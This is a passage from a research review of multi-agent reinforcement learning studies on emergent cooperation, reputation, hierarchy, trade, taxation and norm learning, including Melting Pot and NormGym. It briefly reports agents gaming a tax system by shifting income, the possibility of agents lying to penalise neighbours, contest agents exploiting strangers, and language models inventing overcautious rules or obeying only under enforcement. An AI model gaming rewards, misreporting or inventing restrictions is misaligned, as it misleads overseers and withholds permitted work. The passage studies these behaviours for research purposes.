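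Earlier methods fixed part of this in advance. In one, agents used stern judging, a rule from the leading eight that approves of helping those in good standing and refusing those in bad standing. Another, LR2, multiplied an agent's reward by $0.5 + 0.5\xi$, where $\xi$ is its reputation, measured as its average score among its neighbours. Song and colleagues found that this multiplier increases the loss from exploitation for agents with good reputations, which discourages cooperation early on, when exploitation is common. For example, a cooperator whose unscaled loss is 0.3 loses the full 0.3 when its reputation is 1, but only 0.15 when its reputation is 0.

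Song and colleagues first placed one COOPER agent among agents with fixed rules. In one test, the others cooperated only with partners whose reputation was above 0.5, and raised a partner's reputation by 0.25 each time it cooperated. Among themselves, they would have defected forever. The COOPER agent cooperated until its reputation passed the threshold, and they then cooperated with it. When it was at the hub of the network, its good opinion of its partners spread through gossip, and they began to cooperate with each other too. COOPER earned more than rival methods, including those with built-in judging rules. However, in this test it learned from both game reward and a term the researchers added to pull its scores towards its neighbours' average.

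They switched that term off for groups of only COOPER agents, which had to develop a way of judging from scratch. The agents played a donation game, where the helper loses 0.3 and the partner gains 0.5. The table shows how often they cooperated on a network with a few well-connected hubs.

| Set-up | Rate of cooperation |
|---|---|
| 10 agents, all scores start at 0 | 0.73 |
| 30 agents | 0.40 |
| 60 agents | 0.34 |
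| 10 agents, scores start at 1 | 0.38 |
| 10 agents, scores start at −1 | 0.56 |
| 10 agents, scores start at random values | 0.48 |
| 10 agents that can misreport their scores | 0.47 |

Song and colleagues suggest that cooperation fell in larger groups because gossip took longer to reach everyone. The larger groups may also have needed more training, since all groups trained for the same number of steps. Changing the starting score from 0 to 1 nearly halved cooperation.

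In a network where every agent gossiped with every other, all ten agents converged on the same strange rule. After cooperating with a partner, an agent lowers the partner's score by about 1, and after defecting it raises the score by about 1. The score therefore mostly records whether the agent itself cooperated last time and reflects little about the partner's character. An agent cooperates if the score is above −0.3 and defects if it is below −0.6. Two such agents start at 0 and cooperate, which lowers both scores to −1. They then both defect, which returns the scores to 0, and the cycle repeats. Each agent's reward alternates between 0.2 and 0, so it averages half of what steady cooperation would earn.

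Song and colleagues argue that this norm is stable because an agent that defects when it should cooperate gains 0.3 in that round, but then loses 0.3 when it has to help a partner that refuses. But under the same rules, an agent that always defected would get 0.5 in every other round, an average of 0.25 per round, compared with 0.1 for following the norm. Its partner would never respond to the defections, because the partner's behaviour depends only on its own last move. If the norm is stable among the trained agents, something missing from this simplified account, such as gossip, must protect it.

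### Rank

In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) studied a simpler institution, the pecking order. They trained 300 populations of six agents to play the game of chicken in random pairs. Each agent sees only its opponent's identity and chooses between hawk and dove. Two doves get 0 each, and two hawks lose 10 each. If a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 5 and the dove loses 2.

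With these payoffs, an agent does better by yielding if its opponent plays hawk more than 5/13 (about 38 per cent) of the time. A small early difference between two agents therefore tends to grow until one always plays hawk and the other always yields. A subordinate that rebels usually loses 10 instead of 2, because the dominant agent keeps playing hawk out of habit. Every agent with a subordinate enforces the hierarchy this way, without having to punish rebels separately.

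The 300 populations settled on 248 different hierarchies, and only 17 of these contained a cycle, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A. Six agents form 15 pairs, so there are $2^{15}$, or 32,768, possible patterns of dominance, of which only 720 have no cycles. If each pair had settled its relationship independently, only about 2 per cent of the hierarchies would have had no cycles. Cycles were probably rare because an agent's network applies what it learns from one opponent to the others, so an agent that wins often becomes bolder in general. Biologists describe a similar "winner effect" in animals.

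The agents also passed their hierarchy on to newcomers. Rachum and colleagues replaced four members of a group with untrained agents, leaving two experienced ones. Relationships between the newcomers typically matched the old hierarchy in 80 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

The designers supplied no ranks and no reward for respecting them, but the game strongly favoured a hierarchy. A hawk and a dove together earn 3, while two doves earn nothing, so this version of chicken fails the third condition for a social dilemma given in the first section. Taking turns would have produced the same total and shared it equally, but the agents couldn't do that because they saw who their opponent was and not what had happened last time. The more noise the researchers added to the identities, the weaker dominance became.

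### Barter

In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022) asked whether agents could learn to trade. In their grid world, Fruit Market, ten players gather and eat apples and bananas. Half are apple farmers, who always succeed in picking apples but have only a 5 per cent chance per step of picking bananas. They get 1 point for eating an apple and 8 for a banana. The other half are banana farmers, for whom these odds and rewards are reversed.

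An apple farmer can make an offer such as "2 apples for 1 banana", with up to three of each fruit. Players within four squares can see it. If two nearby players make compatible offers, the program swaps the fruit. Even at the worst possible price, three apples for one banana, an apple farmer gains by trading, since the three apples are worth 3 points to it and the banana is worth 8.

The agents learned to specialise and trade, and they arrived at prices by themselves. When apple and banana trees were equally common, they first exchanged one apple for one banana, then two for two, then briefly three apples for two bananas, and finally three for three. When apple trees were twice as common, the price settled at three apples for two bananas. Banana farmers gained most from the extra apple trees, since they were the ones who wanted apples. Johanson and colleagues also varied the number of trees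 of each kind from a fifth to five times the usual number, and prices and production mostly changed as basic economics predicts.

On maps where apples and bananas grew in different regions, prices came to differ from place to place. Some agents then became merchants, a role the designers had not created. They bought fruit where it was cheap and sold it where it was expensive, earning more than they would have by farming.

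Agents in Fruit Market discovered prices and arbitrage, but only after Johanson and colleagues had ruled out theft and made trade very rewarding. The program handles the hardest part of a market, which is making exchange safe. Each swap happens in a single step, so no player can take a neighbour's fruit and run. The program also gives priority to the most generous offer. A seller who offers three apples when everyone else offers two gets the next sale, so agents quickly learn what a better offer brings. When Johanson and colleagues replaced this system with simpler actions, such as dropping fruit or giving it away, the agents did not learn to trade sensibly. They also found that agents without fixed roles more easily learned to gather everything for themselves.

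### Paying others to cooperate

Agents can also send reward to each other directly. The simplest method, gifting, gives each agent an extra action for doing this. An ordinary learner has difficulty learning to give if giving reduces its own reward, because the loss is immediate but the benefit comes only after the recipient has learned to behave differently.

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) deals with the delay in much the same way as LOLA, the method that anticipates a partner's learning. Its method, LIO, gives each agent a network that looks at what the others do and decides how much reward to send each of them. Let $\kappa^1$ be the adjustable numbers in agent 1's payment network, and $\theta^2$ those in agent 2's policy. Agent 1 first works out how agent 2 would learn from its payments, and then changes the payments to increase its own return after that learning:

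$$\hat\theta^2 = \theta^2 + \beta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2(\theta^2,\kappa^1), \qquad \kappa^1 \leftarrow \kappa^1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\kappa^1}V^1(\hat\theta^2)$$

Here $\beta$ and $\delta$ are the step sizes, and $V^2$ includes the payments. In the helping game, where helping lowers the helper's reward by 1 and raises the partner's by 5, agent 2 learns to help if the payment for helping is above 1. If agent 1 has to fund the payment, it still gains as long as the payment is below 5. In the basic version, agent 1 reads agent 2's parameters directly, while in a second version it estimates them from agent 2's behaviour.

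A payment that works at one scale may fail at another. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, show this with MATE, a method in which agents acknowledge each other's cooperation with tokens of a fixed value $x$. For MATE to sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, the token must satisfy

$$x \ge \max\left\{P - S,\ \frac{T-R}{3}\right\}$$

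With $R = -1$, $S = -3$, $T = 0$ and $P = -2$, a token of 1 is just enough. If all payoffs are multiplied by ten, the dilemma is the same, but agents need a token of 10.

Their own method, DRIVE, uses differences in reward instead. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported one. The program adds the lowest reply to the first agent's reward and subtracts each neighbour's reply from that neighbour's reward. Suppose one agent in the prisoner's dilemma keeps defecting against a cooperator. The defector reports its reward of 0, the cooperator replies with $-3 - 0 = -3$, and the defector ends up with −3 and the cooperator with 0. Cooperating is now better whatever the other agent does, and multiplying all the payoffs by ten doesn't change that.

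Altmann and colleagues compared the methods in the prisoner's dilemma, two versions of the Coin Game and a twelve-player Harvest, with 20 runs each. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE did about equally well in the grid worlds. When rewards grew, shrank or fluctuated during training, DRIVE was mostly unaffected, but cooperation under MATE declined in nearly every case. LIO withstood the changes only in the four-player Coin Game.

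DRIVE leaves less to the agents than LIO does, because its designers wrote the payment rule and agents cannot decline to follow it. If an agent reports its reward and receives no reports itself, the formula simplifies to

$$r_i + \min_j(\bar r_j - r_i) = \min_j \bar r_j$$

where $\bar r_j$ is neighbour $j$'s average reward. The agent's own reward cancels out, and it receives the average of its worst-off neighbour. This is in effect a strong social preference, and it treats an agent that is simply better at finding apples in the same way as one that exploits others. It also relies on honest replies. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could impose undeserved penalties on its neighbours by lying.

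### Binding contracts

Agents may accept a payment and then not do the work. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) removed this risk by letting agents agree to binding contracts that transfer reward between them under stated conditions.

A contract in Cleanup could work as follows. Suppose that cleaning one square of the river takes time in which an agent could have eaten 0.5 apples, and that it makes 1.5 more apples grow, which five agents share equally. The cleaner gets 0.3 apples and gives up 0.5, so a selfish agent won't clean. Now let one agent propose that each of the other four pays the cleaner an amount $m$ per square, with the contract taking effect only if everyone accepts. Cleaning is worthwhile when

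$$0.3 - 0.5 + 4m > 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad m > 0.05$$

and the others gain as long as $m$ is below 0.3. Because a single refusal cancels the deal, nobody can enjoy the clean river without paying.

The group gains one apple per square whatever the payment is, but the payment determines who gets that gain. If the cleaner writes the contract, it can ask each of the others for nearly 0.3 and keep almost all of the gain. If the others write the contract, they can offer barely more than 0.05 and leave the cleaner with almost none of the gain.

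Christoffersen and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If agents can observe the full state of a Markov game and have a rich enough set of contracts to choose from, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the group its highest possible total reward. In such an equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its plan at any point in the game. Roughly, whoever proposes the contract keeps what is left after the others get just enough to accept, so it gains most by making the total as large as possible. The theorem doesn't address how fairly the reward is divided, and it assumes perfectly rational agents. Learning agents had difficulty using contracts in practice, so the researchers developed a training method that led to high totals in several social dilemmas.

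The agents choose the contract terms, but the designers supply enforcement that never fails. The program detects whether an agent has cleaned and transfers the reward automatically. This also eliminates second-order free-riding, because no agent has to give up anything to enforce the contract.

The proposer also has to know what the others would accept. In *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, Helou (2026) shows how one party can find this out when it pays another that is still learning. The payer first experiments to estimate the smallest payment that would change the other party's action, then uses payments of that size to steer it. If the other party explores enough and learns reasonably well, the average loss compared with the best possible joint outcome shrinks towards zero over time.

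### A mediator that chooses the leader

A mediator is a central agent that others trust to make some decisions for the group. In *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025), the mediator mainly decides who leads. In each round, the leader acts first and the followers respond in a fixed way. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, if the leader cooperates, it gets 2 and a follower gets 1. If the leader defects, it gets 3 and a follower loses 2.

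Each episode has four rounds. With two players, a permanent leader that always defects ends with 12 points and its follower with −8. If the players take turns leading, each gets 2 points if both defect and 6 if both cooperate, but a selfish leader needs a reason to give up the extra point it gets from defecting.

The mediator learns to maximise the return of the worst-off agent. It tracks what every agent has earned, so it can reward a fair leader by choosing that agent again. This doesn't work in the last round, because there is no later round in which to choose the leader. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi therefore let the mediator threaten to transfer reward between agents at the end of the episode unless the leader has behaved well.

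In games with two and four players, the worst-off agent did better under this mediator than with a permanent leader, alternating leaders or leaders chosen by vote. The mediator reached the fairest possible outcome in a version of chicken and came close in the prisoner's dilemma. Results under voting varied widely because selfish agents often failed to agree on a leader. Without the final threat, leaders tended to defect at the end.

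Here the agents learned to lead fairly, but the designers defined fairness and gave the mediator the power to confiscate reward. The designers also fixed how followers responded, so a follower could never resist a bad leader.

### Taxes from above

*The AI Economist* (Zheng et al., 2020) introduced the best-known simulation of a tax system run by a central planner. Agents in a small economy gather resources, trade and build, and each learns to maximise its own utility after tax. The planner learns one tax schedule for all agents, with income brackets like those of the US federal income tax. Its reward is a measure of social welfare chosen by the designers.

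Training the agents and the tax planner together is unstable, because each new tax schedule changes how the agents should work, and their response changes which schedule is best. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how the researchers first trained the agents under random taxes, to give them some experience of many schedules, and only then let the planner learn alongside them.

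In a one-step economy, where economists can calculate the optimal tax, the planner found essentially the same schedule. No such solution exists for the richer economy, but *The AI Economist* (2021), a later version of the work, reports that the planner balanced equality and productivity substantially better than the alternatives tested. The agents specialised in different kinds of work and also learned to game the taxes by shifting income between periods. For example, if the rate is 40 per cent on the first 50 units of income in a period and 10 per cent above that, an agent that earns 50 in each of two periods pays 40 in total, while one that earns 100 in one period and nothing in the other pays 25. The planner had to find taxes that worked despite this behaviour.

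The survey points out two limits. The planner can allow only for responses that the simulation makes possible, so a world without emigration or hidden income gives it no reason to worry about either. And which tax schedule is best depends on the measure of welfare. Suppose one schedule leaves two agents with incomes of 10 and 2, and another leaves them with 6 and 5. A planner that maximises total income prefers the first. One that multiplies total income by the equality measure from the first section prefers the second, by 10.5 to 8. (Other researchers have trained redistribution rules for groups of people, whose own votes can settle which rule is better.)

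Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game*, simulated several governments that compete for capital. Each taxes its own households and tries to maximise the logarithm of output multiplied by a measure of equality. Capital moves towards lower taxes. If group $n$ has capital $K^{(n)}$ and a capital tax of $\tau^{(n)}$, and the average tax is $\bar\tau$, the yearly flow into the group is

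$$-\phi\left(\tau^{(n)} - \bar\tau\right)K^{(n)}$$

With $\phi = 1$, a government whose tax is 5 percentage points above the average loses 5 per cent of its capital a year. Guo and colleagues increased $\phi$ gradually from zero during training, so governments learned how their own households respond before they faced competition. They also made governments keep each policy for several years to give households time to adjust.

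The table compares this method with independent PPO, in which every government and household learns separately.

| Average outcome | Independent PPO, 2 groups | Guo's method, 2 groups | Independent PPO, 5 groups | Guo's method, 5 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output (millions) | 5.16 | 5.37 | 5.29 | 5.21 |
| Household consumption (thousands) | 26.0 | 24.8 | 12.7 | 20.2 |
| Income inequality (Gini) | 27.7% | 26.3% | 36.0% | 29.4% |

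With two groups, the new method produced 4.1 per cent more output than independent PPO, with 5 per cent less inequality. But two other standard methods produced almost the same output as the new one (5.32 and 5.35 million), and the differences were well within the margin of error. With five groups, the new method had the lowest inequality and highest consumption of the four methods, but also the lowest output. Whether this is better policy depends on how much equality is worth, which the designers had decided when they set the governments' objective.

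Under the new method, the average capital tax rose from about 17 to 23 per cent of its permitted range as the number of governments went from two to five, whereas standard economic theory suggests that governments competing for mobile capital will undercut each other's taxes. Since capital responds only to differences in tax, governments that raise their rates together lose none of it. The governments may have let their rates drift up together without discovering that they could gain by undercutting each other.

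### Regulating the group instead

Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, argue that researchers who know what group behaviour they want should train a reward that produces it, and not just wait to see what emerges. Their method learns the reward from the results of whole games, as did the study described earlier that ranked games of Harvest by how well agents withstood a loss of apples, but it keeps learning as the agents improve.

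After each episode of Harvest, a program scores the group on a chosen measure, such as efficiency or equality. A neural network shared by all agents then learns to assign a reward $\hat r(o,a)$ to each observation and action, so that better episodes get higher totals. If the predicted rewards in episodes $x$ and $y$ add up to $s_x$ and $s_y$, the network's estimate of the probability that $x$ was better is

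$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{s_x}}{e^{s_x} + e^{s_y}}$$

With totals of 12 and 10, the probability that the higher total is ranked first is 88 per cent. Training brings these probabilities into line with the actual rankings. Each agent then learns only from the predicted reward and gets no direct reward for eating apples.

Agents trained with PPO and rewarded for their own apples overharvested and never recovered. Those with the learned reward recovered and then harvested sustainably. In one of the two versions, the network learned, without being programmed to, to give less reward for eating an isolated apple than for eating one surrounded by others, which is the key to preserving the stock. In the other version, equality declined when the researchers optimised efficiency alone. Equality stayed high in both versions when they optimised the product of efficiency and equality.

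The comparison makes selfish learning look somewhat worse than it is. When Caftory and colleagues also trained selfish agents with deep Q-learning, as Perolat and colleagues had done, the agents eventually recovered from overharvesting, though it took much longer. The permanent failure seen in the comparison may therefore be partly due to PPO.

A deeper objection is that someone has to choose the goal. Caftory and colleagues accept that a fixed score may be inadequate when people disagree about what they want or change their minds. They also warn that the technique could be used to manipulate people, though they note that social media platforms already steer users' behaviour towards the narrow goal of engagement. Their method makes the goal explicit, so people can at least debate it, but it doesn't give them a way to resolve their disagreements.

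Someone also has to enforce the shared goal. This takes no effort in the simulation, because the researchers control every agent and can replace its reward. A company that runs a fleet of warehouse robots has the same control and may have little reason to wait for norms to emerge. But if competing companies run driverless cars on the same roads, each would have to install the shared reward in its own cars, and each could gain by secretly giving its own passengers more weight. Policing this would bring back the problem of second-order free riders.

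## Tests with unfamiliar partners and unfamiliar rules

In most of the simulations so far, researchers judged agents by how well they did with the partners they had trained with. But driverless cars from competing companies would have to share the road without having trained together. A group that shares the cleaning smoothly may have learned something general about cooperation, or each member may just have adapted to its neighbours' habits. The group's collective return is the same either way. To find out which happened, researchers place trained agents with unfamiliar partners, or put a new agent into a community whose rules it hasn't learned.

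### Residents and visitors

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents Melting Pot, a suite that tests agents with unfamiliar partners. Each test combines a substrate, which is the physical world, including the map, the objects and how they behave, with a background population of players that the designers prepared in advance. Users may train their own agents, called the focal population, in the substrate by any method and for as long as they like. These agents meet the background players only in the test, after their networks have been fixed.

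The designers made most background players by rewarding agents for particular events, such as eating an apple or hitting another player, and then combining the resulting behaviours with simple programmed rules. For example, one background player in Cleanup cleans only when others are cleaning.

If the focal agents outnumber the background players, they are residents, and the test is whether they keep cooperating with a few unfamiliar players among them. If the background players are in the majority, the focal agents are visitors and have to adapt to the majority's behavior. In a third test, every player is a copy of the same focal agent. This exposes agents that do well only because others do a different job, such as an agent that always eats while its partners clean.

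The score is the average return of the $m$ focal agents, rescaled so that the worst agent tested on that scenario gets 0 and the best gets 1:

$$\bar R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{focal}} R_i, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{\bar R - \bar R_{\min}}{\bar R_{\max} - \bar R_{\min}}$$

Scores are scaled so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. The worst is usually an agent that acts at random, and the best is usually an "exploiter" that trained on the test scenario itself. This scale can mislead. In the Coin Game, random agents lose heavily by taking each other's coins. Suppose they average −100, the best agents get 5, and a pair of steady defectors gets 0. The defectors' scaled score is then 0.95. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) warn in *Melting Pot 2.0* that all their agents seemed to do well in this game, although none had learned to cooperate.

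### Selfish and pro-social agents among strangers

Leibo and colleagues trained three learning algorithms in 21 worlds and tested them in about 85 scenarios. Each algorithm had a selfish version and, except in purely competitive games, a pro-social version whose agents shared all their rewards during training. The selfish versions did better on average with unfamiliar partners. In the stag hunt, two of the pro-social versions did as well as their selfish counterparts in training but much worse in the tests. They had met only cooperators in training, so defectors could exploit them. The exception was Cleanup, where only pro-social agents did significantly better than agents acting at random.

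The background players generally earned more when their partners were pro-social. The main score leaves this out because it counts only the focal agents' earnings.

Version 2.0 has more than 50 worlds and 250 scenarios. Agapiou and colleagues again found that selfish agents did better overall, but pro-social agents now did better in several more worlds, including versions of Harvest and the stag hunt. The simplest algorithm also went from last to first in the rankings, probably because it had gained a component that rescales rewards. Rankings in these tests can therefore depend on engineering details that have little to do with cooperation.

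### The contest

In 2023 the suite was used for a public contest with more than 600 participants (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024, *Melting Pot Contest*). Entrants prepared agents for four worlds: Cleanup, Allelopathic Harvest, a game of claiming territory and an eight-player prisoner's dilemma. Entrants could practise on 22 public scenarios, and the organisers then tested the agents on 51 hidden ones. Eight of the 23 teams in the final beat the best earlier result.

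The winning agents were hand-written programs, one for each world, with no learned behaviour. Each program searched for the shortest route to its goals, distinguished teammates from strangers and stayed out of range of beams. The designers improved the programs by watching them play and fixing what went wrong. The best entries that did use learning mostly combined standard algorithms with extra rewards designed for each world. One team trained its agents to maximise their total reward, but had to add background players in two worlds because the agents picked up bad habits without competitors.

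The success didn't generalise far. The top two teams did extremely well in a few worlds and badly in others. Teams whose own agents earned a lot often left the background players with little, and this was worst for the hand-written programs. In one recorded game, two agents from the same team eliminated the only stranger and then divided the territory peacefully between them. Trivedi and colleagues had not expected entrants to exploit the difference between teammates and strangers. They also concluded that the hidden scenarios were too similar to the public ones.

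Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed the results. They labelled each scenario with the cooperative abilities it required and fitted a statistical model in which an agent is more likely to succeed the further its ability exceeds the requirement. The top entries tended to score well in scenarios that required no pro-social ability, and some lower-ranked agents appeared to be better cooperators. Although these estimates depend on labels that Tešić and colleagues think need refining, they are consistent with the recorded games.

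### After the contest

Trivedi and colleagues called Melting Pot an "unsolved problem", but attention has partly moved elsewhere. The successor contest, described in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), tested language-model agents in a simulation that runs in ordinary language. Part of the reason for the shift is the amount of computation Melting Pot requires. According to *SocialJax*, training in the original suite takes more than 1,000 processors or a very long time. *SocialJax* offers nine worlds, mostly adapted from Melting Pot, in which training runs at least 50 times faster.

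Researchers also use the worlds without the unfamiliar partners. *CoDreamer* (2024) left out the test scenarios because it studied teamwork. *ActionParty* (2026) used 46 of the worlds to train a video-generation model, and *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) used three to test a method for giving game characters distinct personalities. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) kept to the original purpose on a small scale, testing agents with three of the official background players in one two-player world.

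*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in worlds whose rules are hidden from them. In its version of Cleanup, agents pick up tools, and the last two they picked up, in order, determine what they can clean. Only seven of the 16 possible pairs do anything, which allows more than 57 million sets of rules. In its version of Harvest, an apple's colour and ripeness determine both its value and how fast it regrows. Each team was five copies of the same language model. The teams played five trials of up to 400 steps under the same rules, and the models could keep notes between trials.

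Of the eight models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 did best in both worlds. Discovering the rules often raised the teams' returns but didn't reliably keep them cooperating. In Cleanup, fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning, and in Harvest every team eventually ate the last apple. When Guo and colleagues mixed different models in one team, a single cooperative agent kept the river clean for everyone, though this lowered its own return. It couldn't save the orchard, because the other agents could eat any apples it left on the trees. Each model was tested on only three sets of rules, so small differences between models are weak evidence that one is better than another.

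### A newcomer and a hidden rule

The hidden rules in that study are facts about tools and trees, whereas *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) hides a rule about what the community permits. It places a newcomer in a café with several other agents. The newcomer has two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving by a door, each worth 10 points. It can physically break the rule, but if it does, a red cross appears on it for one step and it loses 20 points, which cancels the reward for both goals.

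There are 50 rules in four families:

- **Access** (12 rules) concerns where agents may go. For example, everyone must leave by the left door.
- **Procedure** (11 rules) concerns how or when an agent may act. For example, nobody may move on two turns in a row.
- **Coordination** (16 rules) concerns where agents stand relative to each other. All of these rules prescribe the shape of a queue, such as a zigzag or a staircase.
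- **Allocation** (11 rules) concerns who gets a shared resource. For example, agents in orange shirts must leave by one door and agents in green shirts by another.

The rules are deliberately arbitrary, like the invented norms in *Reading the Room*, so that a language model can't rely on its training data. It has to learn from what it sees that, for example, customers at this café queue in a staircase.

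The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the rule. The other agents follow it, except one that ignores it, which lets the newcomer observe violations. At every step, the newcomer writes down what it thinks the rule is and how confident it is. Li and colleagues then fix its last answer and test the newcomer in three new episodes in the café and three in another place, such as a bank or library. They arrange each episode so that the shortest route breaks the rule. The newcomer succeeds only if it completes both goals without any violations.

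They tested seven language models that can read images, and trained deep Q-learning agents from scratch for each rule. The table shows the percentage of successful episodes. The family columns refer to the café.

| Agent | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All, café | All, new place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69 | 48 | 67 | 30 | 55 | 51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69 | 45 | 21 | 48 | 44 | 41 |
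| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36 | 0 | 38 | 15 | 24 | 17 |
| Best Q-learner | 44 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 13 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 100 | 85 | 92 | 85 | 91 | 89 |
| Best human attempts | 100 | 100 | 88 | 67 | 88 | 88 |

The four smaller models succeeded in at most 4 per cent of episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol did twice as well when it was told the rule, so most of its failures came from not working it out. The Q-learners had a million steps instead of 200, and most still failed to complete their errands. One version always completed its errands when the penalties for violations and collisions were removed, so the penalties seem to have discouraged the agents from moving before they could learn which moves were safe.

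The human figure is less comparable with the language models' scores than it looks. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 rules, or about four attempts per rule, and Li and colleagues reported only the best result for each rule. They wanted to confirm that people could solve the tasks, not to measure how well people usually do. The models' scores are also not the limit of what language models can do, since Guo and colleagues had already tested newer models from two of the three companies.

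### What the models learned from

The stronger models' stated beliefs improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then hardly at all, even though the models kept breaking the rule and being penalised. A model's belief improved most after its own violations, less after it saw others penalised, and almost never after it saw others behave correctly. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol mistakenly inferred that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw other agents make 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without penalty, but abandoned the belief only when it was penalised itself.

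Li and colleagues conclude that the models rely too heavily on first-hand experience, whereas their human participants mostly reported learning from others' conduct, alone or together with their own mistakes. But the set-up may exaggerate the difference. The prompt told a model in words when it had been penalised, while other agents' penalties appeared as marks in the picture. The model's detailed memory also covered only the last ten steps, plus up to five older ones with penalties, so most of those 173 harmless moves would have dropped out.

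A newcomer might also pass by copying others without working out the rule. To check this, Li and colleagues took eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still succeeded every time with six of the rules, but less often with the other two, both of which forbade a particular door. In one of those cases it took the pauses as evidence of a rule about queueing and giving way.

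Training helped a little. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 33 of the rules and tested it on the other 17. The best training taught the model both to choose permitted actions and to judge whether other agents' actions were allowed. It raised the success rate from zero to 13.7 per cent (seven of 51 episodes), but the model's beliefs still barely changed when it watched other agents.

### Inferring rules by probability

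An older approach is to learn norms mainly by watching others. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, proposed that people assume everyone shares the same constraints and look for the ones that best explain what everyone does. Their model closely predicted people's inferences. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, used this idea to build a learning agent for a world that combines features of Cleanup and Harvest.

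Their newcomer starts with a list of 68 possible rules. Some are prohibitions, such as not taking apples from another agent's territory. Others are obligations with a trigger and a deadline, such as cleaning the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30 per cent polluted. For each rule $\nu$, the newcomer plans what an agent would do if the rule were in force. When it sees an action $a$ in situation $s$, it updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

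$$P(\nu \mid a, s) \propto \pi(a \mid s, \nu)\,P(\nu)$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s, \nu)$ is the probability that an agent following the rule would act that way. Suppose the newcomer gives the rule about territory a 5 per cent chance of being in force. It expects an agent to leave a neighbour's apples alone 95 per cent of the time if the rule exists, and 20 per cent of the time if it doesn't. Each time it sees an agent leave the apples alone, the odds that the rule exists rise by a factor of 4.75. After four such observations, it is 96 per cent confident in the rule, without having seen a violation or a punishment. The language models in NormGym hardly used this kind of evidence.

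In the main experiment, three experienced agents followed five of the 68 rules. The newcomer learned most of them within 300 steps, whereas agents that learn from sanctions by trial and error need millions. By the end it had found 83 per cent of the real rules on average, but only 32 per cent of the rules it believed in were real. Some of the false rules merely overlapped with real ones, and others came from coincidence. For instance, because the agents kept the river fairly clean, the newcomer never saw anyone move while it was very dirty, and concluded that moving then was forbidden. The newcomer also tended to miss the rule that farmers must pay cleaners, probably because farmers had trouble catching up with the cleaners to pay them.

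Oldenburg and Tan also replaced old agents with newcomers over several generations. A prohibition on overharvesting survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations died out because agents had fewer chances to see anyone fulfil them. In another experiment, three agents that began with no firm beliefs about the rules came to agree on some rules, many of them pointless. When one agent tried out a possible rule, the others took its behaviour as evidence that the rule existed.

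The newcomer's speed comes largely from what the designers supplied. They gave it a list of possible rules, a working model of the world, a full view of everyone's actions, the assumption that everyone follows the same rules, and a built-in penalty for breaking any rule it believed was in force. It only had to learn which of the listed rules applied, whereas the language models in NormGym had no list of possible rules.

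### Obeying a rule and understanding it

A high score in Melting Pot shows that agents can earn high rewards among strangers, but the contest winner did this without learning any norm. In one visitor scenario of Allelopathic Harvest, four agents that prefer red berries join twelve that plant green. The designers intended the visitors to accept the local custom. But the score depends on what the visitors eat, so they might also do well by planting nothing and eating what the residents grow.

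NormGym is stricter because the newcomer must complete its errands and keep to the rule. An agent that passes in a new building has learned more than a route through the café, but it may still have the rule partly wrong. Li and colleagues split the models' final beliefs into separate statements and found that 43 per cent of those from Claude Opus 5, the most successful model, were extra rules that did not exist. Many of these were about areas it thought it should avoid. Avoiding a harmless area rarely causes a violation, so an overcautious newcomer can pass.

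It is also hard to tell whether a successful newcomer has learned a norm or has only learned to avoid a penalty. In NormGym, the program penalises every violation immediately, and the other agents play no part. An agent that avoided the forbidden door only because of the penalty would score as well as one that understood that the community disapproves of using it. The two would behave differently if the community stopped disapproving, if nobody was watching, or if the newcomer moved to a café with other customs. The tests cannot reveal this difference because the rule and its enforcement stay the same throughout each one.

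People who understand a norm can also tell when someone else has broken it, and may object. Li and colleagues adopt a definition of normative competence that includes adjusting how one sanctions others, but their newcomers can only move or wait. Melting Pot gives agents a beam they can use to punish others. In another scenario of Allelopathic Harvest, two visitors join fourteen residents, and the designers expect the residents to punish the visitors if they plant the wrong colour. But the score measures only how much the residents earn, not whom they punish.

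## Comparisons with groups of people

Researchers used Cleanup in many simulations before anyone compared its agents with people playing the same game. Without such a comparison, it is hard to know whether we can learn anything about real societies from simulated ones. A few studies have now made such comparisons, and others have used learning systems to design rules for groups of people.

### People in Cleanup

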